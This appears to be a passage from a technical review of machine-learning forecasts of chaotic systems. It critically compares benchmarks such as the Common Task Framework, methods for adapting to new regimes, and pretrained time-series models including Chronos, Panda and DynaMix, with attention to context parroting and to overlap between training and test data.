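Trede and colleagues write that their approach works without explicit knowledge of the control parameter. The network can be trained without it, but to make a prediction for $\rho = 30$ they need the corresponding feature. They find it by plotting the learned features against the known values of $\rho$ and extending a fitted curve. They choose between two kinds of power law and a parabola by checking which best predicts held-out training systems. The method thus needs no data from the new regime, but the user must still know the parameter's value in every training system and in the new one, much as with a reservoir computer.

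### The Common Task Framework

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods on data they generated themselves. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) proposes hidden test sets instead. Participants receive training data and submit predictions, which a referee scores. This prevents anyone from retraining a network from new random weights until it happens to do well on the test data.

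The framework began with the Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the latter on 1,024 grid points. Each method gets 12 scores per system: two for forecasting from 10,000 clean steps, four for noisy data, four for forecasting from only 100 steps, and two for new parameter values. The short-term score is

$$100\left(1 - \frac{\lVert \hat y - y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}\right),$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast and $y$ the truth. A perfect forecast gets 100, and Wyder and colleagues cut off scores below −100.

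A score of 50 means different things on the two systems. In the Lorenz system, $z$ is always positive and averages about 24, so $\lVert y\rVert$ is large and even poor forecasts can score well above zero. Based on the variances given earlier for $\rho = 28$, a constant forecast at the mean should score about 47, and a realistic path with the wrong timing about 25. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky solution averages zero, so the same two forecasts would score 0 and −41.

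In the parameter tasks, participants get three series of 10,000 steps from three undisclosed parameter values, followed by 100 steps from a new value, and must forecast the next 1,000 steps. The new value lies between the training values in one task and outside them in the other. These are the scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Lorenz, between | Lorenz, outside | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, between | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, outside |
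| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reservoir computer | 99.8 | 100.0 | 32.4 | 40.1 |
| DeepONet | 85.5 | 76.7 | −4.6 | 8.8 |
| SINDy | 82.4 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| LSTM | 80.6 | 60.1 | −54.1 | −40.3 |
| Neural ODE | 31.4 | 38.0 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Constant at the average | 57.1 | 60.9 | −28.0 | −13.9 |

DeepONet is a network that learns maps between functions, SINDy fits rates of change with a sparse combination of candidate terms, and an LSTM is a recurrent network with a built-in memory. Outside the training range, the LSTM does no better on the Lorenz system than a constant forecast. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, its scores are near −41 or below, which is consistent with forecasts that keep fluctuating but are unrelated to the true path.

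The reservoir computer scores far higher than the other models on both systems, apparently because it learned most of what it needed from the old regimes. In another of the framework's tasks, it trained on only 100 clean Lorenz steps and scored 65.2, slightly below the constant forecast's 66.0. In the parameter tasks it also had only 100 steps from the new regime, but it had 30,000 from other regimes too, and its score was nearly perfect. The comparison is not exact, because the tasks use different stretches of data and perhaps different parameter values.

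On both systems, the reservoir computer did slightly better outside the range of training values than between them. Perhaps the new values were only just outside the range. Wyder and colleagues keep the values secret to protect the test, so we can't measure the size of the shift.

The long-run score for the Lorenz system has a different weakness in that it relies on short samples. It compares 41-bin histograms of the forecast and true values over a final stretch of, for example, 500 steps. Two stretches this short from the same attractor can have quite different histograms, so a perfect simulation that had drifted away from the true path would not score 100. After training on 10,000 clean steps, the reservoir computer scored 99.9 in the short term but only 56.7 in the long run. PyKoopman, which fits a linear system to transformed variables, scored 34.5 in the short term and 89.9 in the long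 run. With such short samples, PyKoopman's higher long-run score is weak evidence that it captured the attractor better.

One set of published results looks like a copying error. SINDy and ODE-LSTM, a variant of the LSTM, have the same two scores for forecasting from 100 clean steps (55.82 and 15.20), with the same standard deviations. SINDy's other results barely vary between runs, so these figures probably belong to ODE-LSTM. This matters because SINDy assumes a form of equation that includes the Lorenz system, so it should be one of the better methods when clean data are scarce.

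The LSTM had the best average over all 12 tasks on the Lorenz system (64.5), and the reservoir computer had the best on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (18.9). Wyder and colleagues used a new model for each task and allowed up to eight hours of tuning per task, so these averages compare methods rather than individual trained models.

*LSTM Variants for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Gokhman, 2026) describes seven networks entered in a 2026 competition that used the framework's Lorenz tasks. All seven shared the same data preparation and forecasting procedure. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads each context window forwards and backwards, scored highest with 58.8. A plain LSTM scored 56.8, and adding an attention mechanism lowered this to 45.7. Gokhman concludes that the bidirectional models generalise better to unfamiliar parameter regimes, and bases this conclusion mainly on their lower errors on the sixth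 of the nine tasks.

In the framework's published layout, however, the sixth and seventh tasks test forecasting from 100 steps, and only the eighth and ninth involve new parameter values. If the competition kept that layout, Gokhman's networks had only 50 training examples in the sixth task, because each example needs a context of 50 steps. Those examples fit into a single batch of 64, so 30 passes through the data update the weights only 30 times. The attention model's large error on this task would then show that it learns slowly, and would not measure how it handles a new regime.

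Gokhman also appears to have treated two of the tasks as 10,000-step forecasts. In the framework, they require a cleaned-up version of the noisy training data, a task on which Wyder and colleagues' LSTM scored above 96. Gokhman also cites a fall in training loss from 0.0289 to 0.0149 as evidence for the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does. For small errors the Huber loss is half the squared error, so most of that fall comes from the difference in scale between the two losses.

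### Adapting to a new regime from a short sample

The parameter tasks don't specify how a method should use the 100 new steps. One systematic approach is to freeze most of the trained model and adjust only a small part to the new data.

*Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin, 2024) uses a pendulum on different planets to illustrate the problem. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.0 seconds to swing back and forth on Earth and 3.3 seconds on Mars. A single network trained on both sets of data without planet labels learns a compromise that fits neither. Separate networks for each planet fit their own data well but do not fit data from the Moon, where the swing takes 4.9 seconds.

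Their model therefore has one network for all environments plus a short context vector $\xi$ for each, so that the rate of change is $f(x, \xi)$. In training, the model has to predict environment $e$ using its own context vector and also using those of other environments. For the latter it applies a Taylor expansion around another environment's vector $\xi^j$:

$$f(x, \xi^e) \approx f(x, \xi^j) + \nabla_\xi f(x, \xi^j)\,(\xi^e - \xi^j).$$

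This approximation is accurate only if the vectors are close together, but they must also differ enough to capture the differences between environments. Balancing these requirements encourages $f$ to vary smoothly with $\xi$. For a new environment, gradient descent adjusts $\xi$ from zero until the model fits the new trajectories, while the network's weights stay fixed. Nzoyem and colleagues report that this method gave the best results outside the training distribution on five of six benchmark problems. GEPS, which Armand Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues introduced in 2024, similarly adapts a small set of parameters to new partial differential equations.

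Nzoyem and colleagues' method adapts to a new regime using data from it, without being given the parameter value. Trede and colleagues' method needs the parameter value but no data from the new regime. The first is useful for forecasting a system that has already changed, and the second for predicting what would happen if it did. Context vectors can still require extrapolation. If the Moon's vector lies outside the range of those for Earth and Mars, the network has to predict well for a value of $\xi$ it was not trained on. Fitting the vector to new data corrects some of the resulting error, but only in the region those data cover.

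Candañedo's method, LISA, leaves the entire trained model unchanged and corrects its output. The model first makes one-step forecasts within the context window, where the true next value is already known, and records its errors $\delta_A$. When it forecasts the unknown next value, it adds an estimate of the error it is about to make. A variant called ALSA uses the weighted average

$$\delta = \sum_A w_A\,\delta_A, \qquad w_A \propto e^{-\beta d_A^2/\varepsilon},$$

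where $d_A$ is the distance between the current situation and situation $A$ in the model's internal coordinates. Errors from similar situations therefore count most. LISA itself estimates the correction with a Gaussian process, which also shrinks it when there are no similar situations in the context. To forecast further ahead, both methods add each forecast to the context and repeat the procedure.

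Candañedo trained on the Lorenz system with its usual parameters and tested on the much more energetic regime with $\rho = 50$. The shortest possible context, 75 steps, provides no past errors to learn from, so the model runs uncorrected. The forecasts followed the new attractor more closely as the context grew. ALSA did best with about 1,200 steps, after which the gains levelled off.

The result also depended on how strictly the methods defined similarity. When only near-identical situations counted as similar, LISA failed to adapt reliably while ALSA remained stable. Both methods got worse when they weighted nearly all past errors equally. On the Rössler system without a regime change, contexts of intermediate length increased the error before longer ones reduced it.

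These results show that a model can adapt to an unfamiliar attractor without retraining, but not that training on the old regime helped. The context contains 1,200 noise-free states from the new regime, and a regression that assumes quadratic equations could estimate their 30 coefficients from those states alone. Comparing LISA with a model fitted only to the context window would show how much LISA gained from the old data, as the framework's 100-step tasks do for the reservoir computer.

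In all of these adaptation tests, the new regime lasts until the end of the forecast. A real shock may be temporary, in which case adapting to it can make the forecast worse. Suppose the mean of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process has just jumped from 0 to 0.5, and the jump will last beyond the forecast horizon with probability $q$. Ignoring the jump adds 0.25 to the squared error of a long-range forecast if the jump lasts, and adapting fully adds 0.25 if it doesn't. The best forecast moves by $0.5q$, and its expected extra error is $0.25\,q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.5$ this is 0.06, about a quarter of the process's variance. With a longer context after the jump, a forecaster could measure its size more precisely, but could still estimate $q$ only from how long earlier shocks lasted or from knowledge of what caused this one.

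## Pretrained models that see only a context window

Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on a large collection of series, then use it to forecast new ones without further training, which they call zero-shot forecasting. The model's only information about a new system comes from the context window, and this changes what a shock test measures. A model trained on the old regime can keep applying patterns from that regime after the shock, whereas a zero-shot model was fitted to neither regime. If the context and horizon both lie in the new regime, the zero-shot model is forecasting just another unfamiliar system. Its error may still differ from the error before the shock, because the new regime is harder or easier to forecast, because it resembles the pretraining data more or less closely, or because the two paths differ by chance. The shift itself can affect the error only if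 it falls inside the context or the horizon.

### Zero-shot forecasts of chaotic systems

Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested zero-shot forecasting on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 starting points each. They used Chronos, which rescales a series, rounds its values to a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and predicts the next token with a language-model architecture. Its pretraining data contained about 100 billion observations but no dynamical systems. Chronos received 512 points (17 Lyapunov times) and forecast the next 300 (10 Lyapunov times). It forecast each coordinate from its own past values alone.

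For comparison, they trained five other models from scratch on the same 512 points: N-BEATS (a deep network of stacked forecasting blocks), TiDE, an LSTM, a small transformer and a reservoir computer. The three largest versions of Chronos had longer valid prediction times than all of these except N-BEATS, reaching about one Lyapunov time. This is impressive for a model that was not trained on the system, but 512 points is very little training data for the others. Reservoir computers can forecast much further when trained on more data, while this version of Chronos cannot use a longer context.

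The results also varied a lot with the starting point. Across 200 starting points on the Lorenz attractor, valid prediction times followed a nearly exponential distribution, so many forecasts failed almost at once and a few lasted several Lyapunov times. Chronos did best when the last 30 points of the context closely resembled an earlier stretch, and this link was stronger for Chronos than for N-BEATS. This suggested that Chronos often succeeded by finding a similar stretch and copying what came next.

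### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2026), in *Context Parroting*, turned this strategy into a forecasting method of its own. It has no trained parameters:

1. Take the last $D$ values of the context, for example the last 10.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out those that end within the last $D$ steps.
3. Pick the stretch with the smallest Euclidean distance.
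4. Copy the values that followed it. If the copy reaches the end of the context before the forecast is long enough, repeat it.

Large language models contain circuits called induction heads that do something similar. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the circuit predicts "B". Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several such circuits together could produce parroting, which might explain why models trained on text can forecast time series.

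They compared the method with pretrained models on the same 135 systems, with a context of 512 points. The table shows valid prediction times in Lyapunov times for three sampling rates:

| Points per Lyapunov time | Parroting | Chronos | TimesFM | Time-MoE | Chronos-Bolt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.70 | 3.93 | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| 30 | 2.15 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

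Parroting came first at every rate, with about a millionth of the computation Chronos needed, and kept its lead when the experimenters added noise. Chronos was better on short contexts, where good matches are rare, so it must also do something besides parroting, such as continuing a local trend. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt failed differently, with forecasts that often flattened towards the mean.

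The accuracy of parroting depends on how close the best match is. On an attractor of dimension $d$, the number of context points within a small distance $r$ of the current state is proportional to $L r^d$, where $L$ is the length of the context. The nearest one lies roughly where this number reaches 1, so its distance shrinks as

$$r \propto L^{-1/d}.$$

Zhang and Gilpin found this power law in both the match distance and the one-step forecast error. Across systems, the measured exponents tracked $1/d$, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Halving the error takes about four times as much context for the Lorenz attractor, which has a dimension of about 2.06, and about 1,000 times as much for a ten-dimensional attractor.

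Because errors grow exponentially, the power law implies that multiplying the context by a factor of $k$ should add $\ln k / d$ Lyapunov times of valid prediction. Doubling it should therefore add only about a third of a Lyapunov time on the Lorenz system.

Going from 50 to 10 points per Lyapunov time makes the same 512 points cover five times as much of the system's motion. In a system with a dimension near 2, this should add about 0.8 Lyapunov times to the score, but the table shows a gain of 3.3. The scoring may explain part of the difference. If the forecast horizon stayed at 300 points, the highest possible score rose from 6 to 30 Lyapunov times. Some of the 135 systems are probably close to periodic, and if one forecast in ten stayed valid to the end at both rates, those forecasts alone would add 2.4 to the average.

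Parroting eventually repeats a fixed block of values, so over a long enough run its forecast is periodic, not chaotic. It can still do well on measures of long-run behaviour. In forecasts of 9,488 points, its divergence from the true attractor was 0.41, compared with 0.51 for DynaMix (a model pretrained on simulated systems) and 0.68 for Chronos. This is possible because the repeated block is a piece of the attractor and the divergence ignores the order of the states. DynaMix did better at ranking the systems by their largest Lyapunov exponent.

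### What a switch inside the context should do

Parroting relies on similar pasts having similar futures, and a change in the equations breaks this assumption for any stretch of data from before the change. The resulting loss of forecast accuracy should depend on the size of the change.

Stretches of context from before a small change in the equations are still useful for forecasting after it. Suppose $\rho$ in the Lorenz system rises from 28 to 28.1, and the closest match in a context of 512 well-spread points is about 1.4 units from the current state. If the equations had not changed, the error of a forecast copied from that match would grow to 8, the standard deviation of a coordinate, in about 1.9 time units. The change adds $0.1x$ to the rate of change of $y$, which is typically about 0.8 per time unit. Even if all of this addition pushed the copy in the worst direction, the error would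 stay below 8 for about 1.5 time units.

After a very large change, old stretches hardly resemble the present, so parroting rarely selects them and forecasts as if the context began at the switch. If only $n$ of the $L$ context points come from the new regime, the forecast horizon shortens by about $\ln(L/n)/d$ Lyapunov times. For the Lorenz system, the reduction is 0.3 Lyapunov times if the switch falls halfway through the context and 1.1 if only the last tenth is new. Changes of intermediate size should do the most harm, because old stretches can match the present closely and then continue differently.

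The recovery should also be slow, with each doubling of $n$ restoring only a third of a Lyapunov time. A model that estimated the new equations would recover much faster, since clean data soon determine their coefficients. The shape of the recovery curve could therefore help distinguish copying from inference about the dynamics.

The closest published test is in Zhang and Gilpin's 2024 study. They multiplied each series by a decaying exponential, so that its swings shrank steadily through the context and the horizon. The valid prediction time of Chronos fell as the decay became stronger. This is expected if Chronos is parroting, because anything copied from earlier is too large. By the study's error measure, a forecast fails once it is 35% too large, so an otherwise perfect match from 200 steps back would fail immediately if the series shrank to less than about 29% of its original size over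 the 812 points. But the test changes only the scale, not the dynamics, so a model could pass by copying the right shape and resizing it.

### Wang's comparison of pretrained models

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang gave Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and two sizes of Chronos-Bolt a context of 336 steps from each simulated system. Wang writes that they "degrade further" when the chaotic systems change, and attributes this to context parroting. The mean squared errors at a horizon of 64 steps tell a more mixed story:

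| System and change | Chronos-2 before | Chronos-2 after | Fern before | Fern after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rössler, parameter shock | 1.04 | 11.0 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| Lorenz, state shock | 54.9 | 53.7 | 1.34 | 1.82 |
| Lorenz, parameter shock | 54.9 | 46.9 | 1.34 | 4.48 |
| Lorenz, regime replacement | 54.9 | 42.6 | 1.34 | 3.77 |
| Lorenz-96, regime replacement | 6.33 | 9.27 | 0.436 | 1.58 |
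| Seasonal process, parameter shock | 0.057 | 0.373 | 0.063 | 0.342 |
| Switching process, parameter shock | 3.35 | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.18 |

On the Lorenz system, all four pretrained models had lower errors after each of the three changes, at both 64 and 192 steps. Fern's error rose in five of those six cases but stayed far below theirs. The changes probably did not make the system itself easier to forecast. TimesFM's error fell by 12% even after the state shock, which does not change the equations, so much of the improvement may have come from the system happening to follow a path that was easier to forecast.

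The pretrained models never received data containing the shock, as their identical Ornstein–Uhlenbeck scores confirmed. A rise in their errors therefore cannot show what happens when a system changes within the context window.

For the seasonal process, we can calculate how much of the rise any forecaster would have suffered. When the cycle is fully predictable, the remaining error comes from the autoregressive noise and averages

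$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{s^2(1-\phi^{2h})}{1-\phi^2}$$

over a horizon of $H$ steps. With $H = 64$, this is 0.053 before the shock and 0.331 after it. Chronos-2's error rose from 0.057 to 0.373, so about 88% of the increase was unavoidable. TimesFM stayed within about 5% of the optimum both times.

On the double well, the pretrained models' errors rose more than tenfold after the parameter shock, but the earlier calculation showed that about 70% of that rise was unavoidable. Among the chaotic systems, their errors rose most on Rössler, between 8-fold and 15-fold at 64 steps. Parroting is an unlikely cause, because the context covers just over half a turn of the system, so there is no earlier turn to copy. The size of the errors also makes parroting unlikely. If copied values have the same mean and variance $V$ as the true ones, their mean squared error cannot exceed $4V$, even if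 every copy is exactly out of step. The variance is about 20 on the unshocked system, so the limit is roughly 80. The larger Chronos-Bolt had an error of 108 at 192 steps before the shock and 444 after it. Its forecasts must have run far outside the attractor, perhaps by extending a steep rise in $z$.

There is also little reason to assume that the models Wang tested parrot. Zhang and Gilpin saw parroting in the original Chronos, which Wang did not test, but found that Chronos-Bolt and an earlier version of TimesFM tended to drift towards the mean instead.

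Fern's low errors on the Lorenz and Rössler systems are strong evidence that training on a system's own data helps, but weaker evidence that Fern's design does. Fern learned from about 25,200 steps of each Lorenz series, 75 times as many as the pretrained models saw in their contexts. If parroting could search that whole series, the power law suggests it would stay accurate for about $\ln 75 / 2.06 = 2.1$ Lyapunov times longer, or 230 steps. This gain alone is longer than the benchmark's longest horizon, so a method that only copies might close much of the gap with Fern.

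On Chua's circuit at 64 steps, Fern's squared error is 0.006 and Chronos-2's is 0.009, a much smaller lead than the "one to two orders of magnitude" that Wang claims for every chaotic system. TimesFM has a better CRPS than Fern on all three versions of the circuit at that horizon. Fern has a large advantage on the circuit only at 192 steps.

### Testing parroting under a switch

A proper test would put the switch inside the context and make the context long enough to contain good matches. The Lorenz system, sampled at 30 points per Lyapunov time with a context of 512 points, would be suitable. The experimenter could raise $\rho$ from 28 to 28.1, 29 and 30, which are all below the range where periodic windows begin.

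Isolating the effect of old data requires three versions of each test context, all ending with the same $n$ points from the new regime and sharing the same true future. In the first version, an unrelated stretch from the old regime comes before those $n$ points. In the second, the earlier stretch comes from the new regime. Both contain an artificial join at the same place, so the join cannot explain a difference between their forecasts. The third version contains only the last $n$ points. If forecasts from the first version are worse than those from the third, the model would forecast better if it ignored the old data.

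Varying $n$ from about 16 to 512 would then trace the recovery curve. The experimenter should also run parroting, to show what copying alone achieves, and a least-squares fit of quadratic equations to the last $n$ points, to show how accurate a forecast the new data allow.

A model whose errors follow those of parroting might still be doing something else that fails in the same places. A more direct test is to change only the values in the context that parroting would copy. If the model is copying them, its forecast should change to match. An equally large edit elsewhere in the context serves as a control, because any edit may affect the forecast a little. The test works with or without a switch and needs no access to the model's internals.

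### Models pretrained on simulated dynamics

Instead of relying on general forecasting data, some researchers pretrain models on dynamical systems. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2026), in *Panda*, started with 129 published chaotic systems and used an evolutionary procedure to produce about 20,000 new ones. They picked two systems at random, added noise to their parameters, and coupled them in one direction:

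$$\dot{x} = f_a(x), \qquad \dot{y} = \kappa_b f_b(y) + \kappa_a f_a(x).$$

The driver $x$ evolves on its own and drives the response $y$, while the constants $\kappa$ balance the sizes of the two terms. Tests then discarded combinations that settled to a fixed point, diverged, repeated themselves or were otherwise not chaotic. Further tests removed series whose statistics changed over time. The resulting model, Panda, was therefore trained on a wide variety of chaotic systems, but not on any series in which the rules change.

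Panda has 21 million parameters. It divides each series into patches of 16 points and, unlike Chronos, has attention layers that combine information across variables. Lai and colleagues held out 20 of the original systems and all their descendants, then tested Panda on about 9,300 systems derived from those 20. Its forecasts over 128 steps had lower errors than those of Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. It also beat a copy of Chronos fine-tuned on Panda's training data, so the data alone do not explain its lead.

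That lead disappeared as the forecasts got longer. Over 512 steps, Panda's average divergence from the true attractor was 3.93, compared with 4.72 for the fine-tuned Chronos. Over 3,584 steps, Panda's was 6.39 and Chronos's was 6.05. Panda's forecasts eventually settled near the mean, while Chronos kept repeating motifs from the context.

Lai and colleagues kept the total number of training points constant and varied the number of systems to test whether variety or quantity mattered more. The training sets ranged from 128 starting points for each of about 156 systems to one starting point for each of 20,000. Errors on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of training systems grew. Panda also outperformed the other models on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, although it was trained only on systems with a few variables.

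DynaMix takes nearly the opposite approach. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, trained it on just 34 chaotic and periodic systems, and it has only about 10,000 parameters. It combines several small recurrent networks, called experts, each of which updates a hidden state $z$ by

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + W\phi(z_t) + h,$$

where $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero in some of the units and leaves the others unchanged. At every step, a separate network looks at the context and the current state and decides how much weight each expert gets. The context thus selects a mixture of dynamics, which DynaMix can run forward for as long as necessary.

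The tests covered 54 other systems, with contexts of 2,000 points and forecasts of 10,000. DynaMix reproduced the attractors and power spectra better than every other pretrained model tested, including Panda and Chronos-2, and its forecasts ten steps ahead were about as accurate as those of the best of them. On the Lorenz system, its forecast had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the true series by the same method. The Chronos forecast had an exponent of 0.02 because it kept repeating one pattern.

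DynaMix could also forecast the Selkov system from starting states outside the region covered by the context. Göring and colleagues' theorem on unvisited parts of the state space implies that the context alone cannot determine what happens there, so the missing assumptions must come from pretraining. These assumptions worked because the Selkov system behaves enough like the systems DynaMix had learned. Relying on them would be riskier for a system with a second, unfamiliar attractor.

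The Panda and DynaMix groups each found their own model to be the best, but their results mostly concern different abilities. Panda is designed to forecast accurately over a fixed short horizon, and DynaMix to produce realistic behaviour over a long one. In their later study of parroting, Zhang and Gilpin confirmed that DynaMix preserves long-run behaviour better than most pretrained models, though parroting had a slightly lower divergence on average. Gilpin also co-wrote the Panda paper, so this comparison is independent of DynaMix's developers but not of Panda's.

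None of these tests includes a change of regime. If a new regime fills the whole context, Panda and DynaMix should treat it as one more unfamiliar system, and they may forecast it well. How they handle a context that mixes two regimes is unknown.

### Test systems in the pretraining data

A model pretrained on simulated systems may have already learned the test system or a close relative of it, a risk that the original Chronos avoided. Testing from a new starting state does not remove this risk, because the path of a chaotic system would be new anyway and the model can carry over the dynamics. Changing $\rho$ from 28 to 28.1 does not remove it either if the pretraining data include Lorenz systems with randomly varied parameters.

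Overlap between training and test systems has complicated the comparison between Panda and DynaMix. Hemmer and Durstewitz point out that Panda's training data included variations of their test systems, which favoured Panda. But Lai and colleagues note that DynaMix was trained on systems from the same pool as Panda's 129 founding systems. Zhang and Gilpin's 135 test systems also come from that pool, so DynaMix had probably been trained on roughly a quarter of them.

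Holding out founders is a good safeguard, but the coupling can weaken it if a held-out founder can be paired with one from the training pool. When the training founder is the driver, the response does not affect it, so its variables follow equations that differ from those in the training data only in their parameters. Such pairs may be common, given the size of the test set. With random pairing, 29% of all pairs would contain at least one of the 20 held-out founders, and more than nine in ten of those would also contain a training founder. That would give about 8,000 test systems for every 20,000 training systems, close to the actual 9,300. Scoring pairs of two held-out founders separately would show whether the overlap affects the results.

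Data from random processes can also end up in both the pretraining and test sets. Several pretrained models, including Chronos, learned partly from series drawn from Gaussian processes, in which any set of values has a joint normal distribution. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is one such process, and whether a model has effectively trained on it depends on which correlation patterns its developers used to generate the series.

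New tests are easy to create when the data come from known equations. An evaluator can draw equations at random after a model's release, as Schötz and colleagues did for their third version of the Lorenz system, and keep the chaotic ones. Disguising a familiar system is less reliable. Lai and colleagues trained Panda on random linear mixtures of variables, so mixing the coordinates of the Lorenz system would not produce a new test for it. A useful report would give separate scores for known systems, known systems with parameters outside the training range, and systems with new equations. If accuracy drops sharply from one group to the next, the overall average is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on an unfamiliar system.

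### Very simple series

Chaotic systems are hard to forecast, so it is not always clear what a model's failure on them means. *Foundations without Fundamentals* introduces SimpleTimeBench, a benchmark of 28 processes, many of them as simple as a straight line or a sine wave. Each series has 208 context points and 48 points to forecast. The paper tests Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, three pretrained models that can use several series at once.

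Chronos-2 forecast most of the simple patterns well, but all three models underestimated exponential growth. The true curve moved 1.9 times as much per step as Chronos-2's forecast. Chronos-2's error was still 63% lower than the error from repeating the last value, so its forecast continued the growth, but not steeply enough. Parroting would do worse because it can never forecast a value above the highest one in the context.

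*Foundations without Fundamentals* also reports a general bias towards the historical mean, but its measure of this bias can mislead because it counts how often the forecast lies on the same side of the true value as the mean, however small the error. Chronos-2 scored 0.98 on straight lines, where 0.5 is ideal, although its error was only 1% of the error from always forecasting the mean. The paper also gives an average of 1.90 for the excess smoothness of Chronos-2's trend and periodic forecasts. This seems to be a mistake, because 1.90 is the figure for exponential growth alone.

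More surprisingly, Chronos-2 failed to make good use of a leading indicator. In these tests, the model receives a second series that is an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so copying its last 48 values would give a forecast with zero error. On random walks, the ratio of Chronos-2's error to that of repeating the target's last value was 1.02 without the indicator and 0.98 with it.

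Chronos-2 can copy from another series when the two are aligned in time. When it received the target's future values as a known future input, its forecast was nearly perfect. It failed to discover the 48-step delay. Discovering a delay is a different skill from parroting, which relies on repeats within one series, and a random walk has few useful repeats.

Fine-tuning on one problem at a time reduced each of them. Training on exponential series improved several measures on them by more than 50%, so the way Chronos-2 rescales its inputs does not make such growth impossible to forecast. Training on leading indicators lowered the errors by 17% to 24%, but the model was still far from solving the task, which requires only copying. Training on all 28 processes together typically improved results by less than 5%. The paper suggests that the architecture cannot hold all these skills at once, but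 says that longer training or a different optimisation method might also help. Training a small model from scratch on the same mixture, and fine-tuning a larger version of Chronos-2 in the same way, would help to separate the two explanations. The paper reports similar trouble with leading indicators in real measurements.

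## Whether the findings carry over to real data

A large lead on a simulated system can almost disappear on real data. The four models that Wang compared on both performed very differently on the Rössler system but almost equally well on ETTh1, one of the electricity transformer series. Perhaps ETTh1 is too unpredictable for a better model to forecast much more accurately, or perhaps the abilities needed for the Rössler system are of little use there. We can't tell which from the transformer data, because nobody knows the lowest error achievable on it.

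### The case for known systems

Wang argues that people pay little attention to the long-run interest-rate projections that US Federal Reserve officials publish every quarter. Instead, they imagine several political and economic scenarios and run a forecast for each, trusting the model to work in all of them. A model should therefore come with what Wang calls a "factory stamp", which lists the changes and noise levels it has withstood. This requires testing on a known system, because the tester has to produce the changes on demand.

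Durstewitz and colleagues argue that almost every time series comes from some dynamical system, whether it describes weather, a brain or an economy. Phenomena such as chaos and bifurcations take the same form in all of these systems, so a method that recovers the dynamics should be useful in many fields. They admit that nothing guarantees a good approximation in practice. Even if the premise is true, two dynamical systems such as an electricity grid and the Lorenz equations can have little in common that matters to a forecaster.

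Wang's comparison with wind tunnels has a similar gap. Engineers can apply wind-tunnel results to a full-size aircraft because they know which quantities have to match, such as the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a flow. Forecasting has partial equivalents, including the horizon in Lyapunov times, the attractor's dimension and the signal-to-noise ratio. Matching these would make a test more relevant, but two systems that match on all three can still differ in how they change.

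### Objections and replies

A test can include only the changes that its designer thought of. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, describe how Winter Storm Uri brought record heating demand, frozen power plants and failing sensors to Texas at the same time in February 2021. Load-forecasting models with low errors on held-out data had never been exposed to this combination. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, errors in demand forecasts grew to several times their usual size.

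Zhao and colleagues see these events as a reason for more simulation. Each event has parameters that an experimenter can describe and combine, such as the size of a demand surge, its duration and the share of sensors that fail. They want benchmarks to report errors as a function of these parameters. Such benchmarks would cover new combinations of known parameters, but not a parameter that nobody had listed.

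Their argument also counts against some of Wang's tests. Independent Gaussian noise has no pattern over time, so it doesn't resemble the errors produced when a group of sensors freezes on the same night. Wang's parameter shocks are closer to what Zhao and colleagues propose.

One proposal is to apply the changes to existing series. This works well for a sensor fault, because the true future stays the same and only the context has to be altered. But if a storm changes demand itself, someone has to decide what the new demand would have been, which requires a model of the system and therefore simulation.

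Another objection is that researchers observe only a small part of most real systems. Wang answers it with delay embedding, a result associated with Floris Takens, as do Durstewitz and colleagues. Under suitable conditions, a long enough run of past values of one variable corresponds one-to-one with the full state of the system. Wang points out that Fern forecasts each Lorenz coordinate from that coordinate's own past.

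The reply is only partly right. In the Lorenz system, the wing the trajectory is in cannot be determined from the history of $z$, because the equations stay the same when $x$ and $y$ change sign. $z$ can still be forecast, but $x$ cannot be inferred. The amount of data needed to find similar histories also grows very quickly with the number of active dimensions. And if something outside the system later changes one of its parameters, the past values may contain no sign of the change.

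The choice of equations can favour one kind of model, even unintentionally. In Wang's results for the unshocked systems at a horizon of 64 steps, Chronos-2's squared error was 41 times Fern's on the Lorenz system. Fern's error was 19% higher than Chronos-2's on the double well and 11% higher on the seasonal process. Fern would therefore be far ahead on a benchmark made up mostly of smooth chaotic systems, but slightly behind on one made up of the double well and the seasonal process.

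The best reply is that people who choose historical datasets have the same power, and that a generator lets others see the choice and change it. Researchers can also limit the problem by reporting results for each system separately, fixing the list of systems before training, or having a referee run the test, as in the Common Task Framework, but none of this makes the chosen systems resemble real ones.

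### Does failing a simple test predict failure in use?

Wang also makes a comparison with software tests, which suggests that failures and passes deserve different weight. A program that fails a test of addition has a fault that will matter wherever it adds, but passing every test doesn't rule out faults that nobody tested for. A forecasting model's failure on a test matters for a real task only if the task needs the ability that the test measures.

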